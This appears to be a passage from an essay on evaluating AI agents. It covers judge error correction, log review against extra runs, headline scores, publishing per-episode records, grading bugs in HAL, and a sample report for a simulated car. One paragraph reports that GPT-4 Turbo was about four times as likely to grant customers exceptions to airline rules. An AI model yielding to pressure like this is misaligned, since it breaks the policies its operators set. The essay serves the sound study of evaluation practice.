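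If testers know how often a judge is wrong, they can correct its results. Let q be the share of episodes it flags, r the share of real violations it catches and f the share of clean episodes it wrongly flags. The true violation rate is then

p = (q − f) / (r − f)

Suppose a judge flags 6% of episodes, wrongly flags 2% of the clean ones, and catches 15 of 27 known violations, as the judge in *Claw-Eval* did. The corrected violation rate is 0.04/0.536, or about 7.5%. *Catching One in Five* (2026) recommends using a judge's measured miss rate to correct the reported quality in this way, instead of only reporting the miss rate beside the result. But 27 known violations are too few to measure the catch rate r well. Its 95% interval runs from about 37% to 72%, so the true violation rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 11%, even if the other two numbers are exact.

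### Would the money be better spent on more runs?

Reviewing records takes money that could be spent on running more episodes. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) respond to the objection that a tester with a limited budget should run the extra episodes instead. They argue that reviewing a record costs less than running an episode, because a judge reads the record only a few times while the agent has to process its growing history at every step. They also argue that testers learn more from reading a few records closely than from extra runs.

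The prices in *OSWorld-Pro* support reviewing every run when the agent is expensive. With GPT-5.6-Sol, a run costs $9.56 and its review costs 82 cents, so skipping the reviews would pay for about 9% more runs and narrow the margin of error by only about 4%. With GPT-5.6-Luna, a run costs 51 cents, which is less than its review, so a tester could review a random sample instead.

The review can also reveal differences between models that their scores don't show. On the airline tasks of τ-bench, Kirgis and colleagues found that two models passed all five attempts on about the same share of tasks. In tasks where the customer pushed for an exception to the rules, GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely as the other model to give in. Scoring more runs in the same way would have made the pass rates more precise but would not have revealed this difference.

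### The case for a headline score

These drawbacks are a good reason to keep one main number. Burnell and colleagues accept that aggregate scores show performance "at a glance" and make systems easy to compare. Patterson and colleagues find them particularly useful for comparing agents and choosing their settings. A program that tries 500 settings overnight and has to select one by morning can't do so if all it has is a Pareto frontier of 40 settings.

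A single score also gives researchers less opportunity to report results selectively. Suppose two equally good agents differ only by chance on twelve unrelated statistics. Each will probably lead on about six, so each developer can publish a table in which its own agent wins every row. If everyone agrees on one score beforehand, only one developer can claim the lead.

A single number gives this protection only if the tasks, the formula and the moment of measurement are also fixed. CURL's Atari score was a single number, but it was taken at its best moment in training. A clear target also directs effort towards whatever it rewards, which is a disadvantage if the reward is wrong.

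### Publishing the episodes

Burnell and colleagues proposed that researchers keep the headline score but also publish every recorded result for each system on each test case, including success or failure, response time, cumulative reward and a partial or full record of what happened. Readers could then calculate their own summaries instead of relying on the headline score. A reader who puts the cost of a wrong refund at $200 could choose agent B, while another could count failures for a particular group of customers.

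Burnell and colleagues cite a 2018 analysis in which only 4% of papers at leading AI conferences fully reported their results. Preparing data to share takes work that brings little credit, and researchers may fear that others will find flaws or publish the next discovery first. Burnell and colleagues suggest that journals and funders could require researchers to share their data, and that researchers could earn citations when others use it.

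Some leaderboards for language-model agents now follow the proposal. HAL has released the logs of all its runs, and Kirgis and colleagues report that SWE-bench, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench have begun releasing theirs. But *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports that most agent benchmarks still don't publish results for each pair of task and agent, and recommends a single file with one row per pair. A small audit, *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026), scored papers from 0 to 1 on how fully they described their evaluations. Papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, compared with 0.66 for papers on older kinds of benchmark, and none of the agent papers disclosed what the tests had cost. Kirgis and colleagues also write that companies releasing new models still ask the public to trust their scores without evidence.

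Shared collections are growing as well. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) introduces one with more than 10.7 million responses to 160,000 test items, and *Every Eval Ever* (2026) offers a common format that also covers agents using tools.

*Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) used HAL's logs to recheck a comparison between two kinds of supporting software on airline tasks. With the same nine models, HAL's general-purpose software scored 13 points lower than software written for the benchmark. But the grading program ran only if a conversation ended in certain ways. It never ran on 49% of the general-purpose agent's episodes, and HAL recorded these as failures. When Liu graded them by the benchmark's rule, the agent's score rose from 0.30 to 0.43 and the gap disappeared.

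Some cost figures were also wrong because HAL had counted some model calls twice. This exactly doubled the reported usage in 70 of 134 runs and left 46 unaffected. Because the error was uneven, it could change which agents appeared on the frontier of accuracy and cost. Each extra statistic depends on more code, and a bug in that code can produce a wrong number that looks plausible.

HAL's maintainers confirmed the errors and added warnings within five weeks, but they had not replaced the old numbers by early November 2026. Liu also found that 68% of the airline records listed the grading program's actions as the agent's, so a count of the agent's actions from those records would be wrong. Publishing episodes makes it possible to find such errors, but only if someone checks the records.

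### A one-page report

The following example describes an imaginary car at the junctions with hidden traffic, with the same reward as before (1 for arriving, −10 for colliding, −0.01 per 0.2-second step) and a 60-second limit. The report begins with the conditions of the test:

- The policy came from the best of ten training runs, which the team selected using 500 separate crossings. The other nine runs had mean returns between −0.12 and 0.33 on those crossings.
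- The final test had 3,000 crossings with randomly generated traffic, and the scoring program graded all of them.
- Before the test, the team chose the collision rate as the main statistic and required its whole 95% interval to be below 0.5%.
- A public file has one row per crossing, with the starting conditions, outcome, duration, return and a link to the recording.

| Measure | Result | 95% interval | Evidence |
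|---|---|---|---|
| Mean return, undiscounted | 0.35 | 0.32 to 0.38 | 3,000 crossings |
| Arrived | 97.0% | 96.3% to 97.6% | 2,910 crossings |
| Ran out of time | 2.8% | 2.3% to 3.5% | 84 crossings |
| Collided | 0.2% | 0.07% to 0.44% | 6 crossings |
| Collided at more than 30 km/h | 0% | Below 0.1% | 0 of 3,000 crossings |
| Mean duration | 12.0 s | 11.6 to 12.4 s | 3,000 crossings |
| Mean braking by other cars | 0.41 s | 0.39 to 0.43 s | 3,000 crossings |
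| Mean return in the worst 10% | −1.19 | −1.43 to −0.95 | 300 crossings |
| Entered without a clear view | 2% | 0.5% to 5% | 4 of 200 random recordings, watched by two people |

The return can be calculated from the other rows. Twelve seconds is 60 steps, so the return is 0.97 − 10 × 0.002 − 0.01 × 60 = 0.35. A reader who thinks a collision should carry a penalty of 100 points can replace the 10 with 100 and get 0.17. A car that never enters the junction has a return of −3.

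The recordings show a danger that the collision count does not capture. If the sample is typical, the car entered about 60 of the 3,000 crossings when it could not see the traffic, and most of these ended safely by luck.

The car meets the team's limit, but a reader may find the limit too generous. It collided six times in 3,000 crossings, or once in every 500. Since a crossing is about 20 metres long, the car collides about once every 10 kilometres it drives through junctions.
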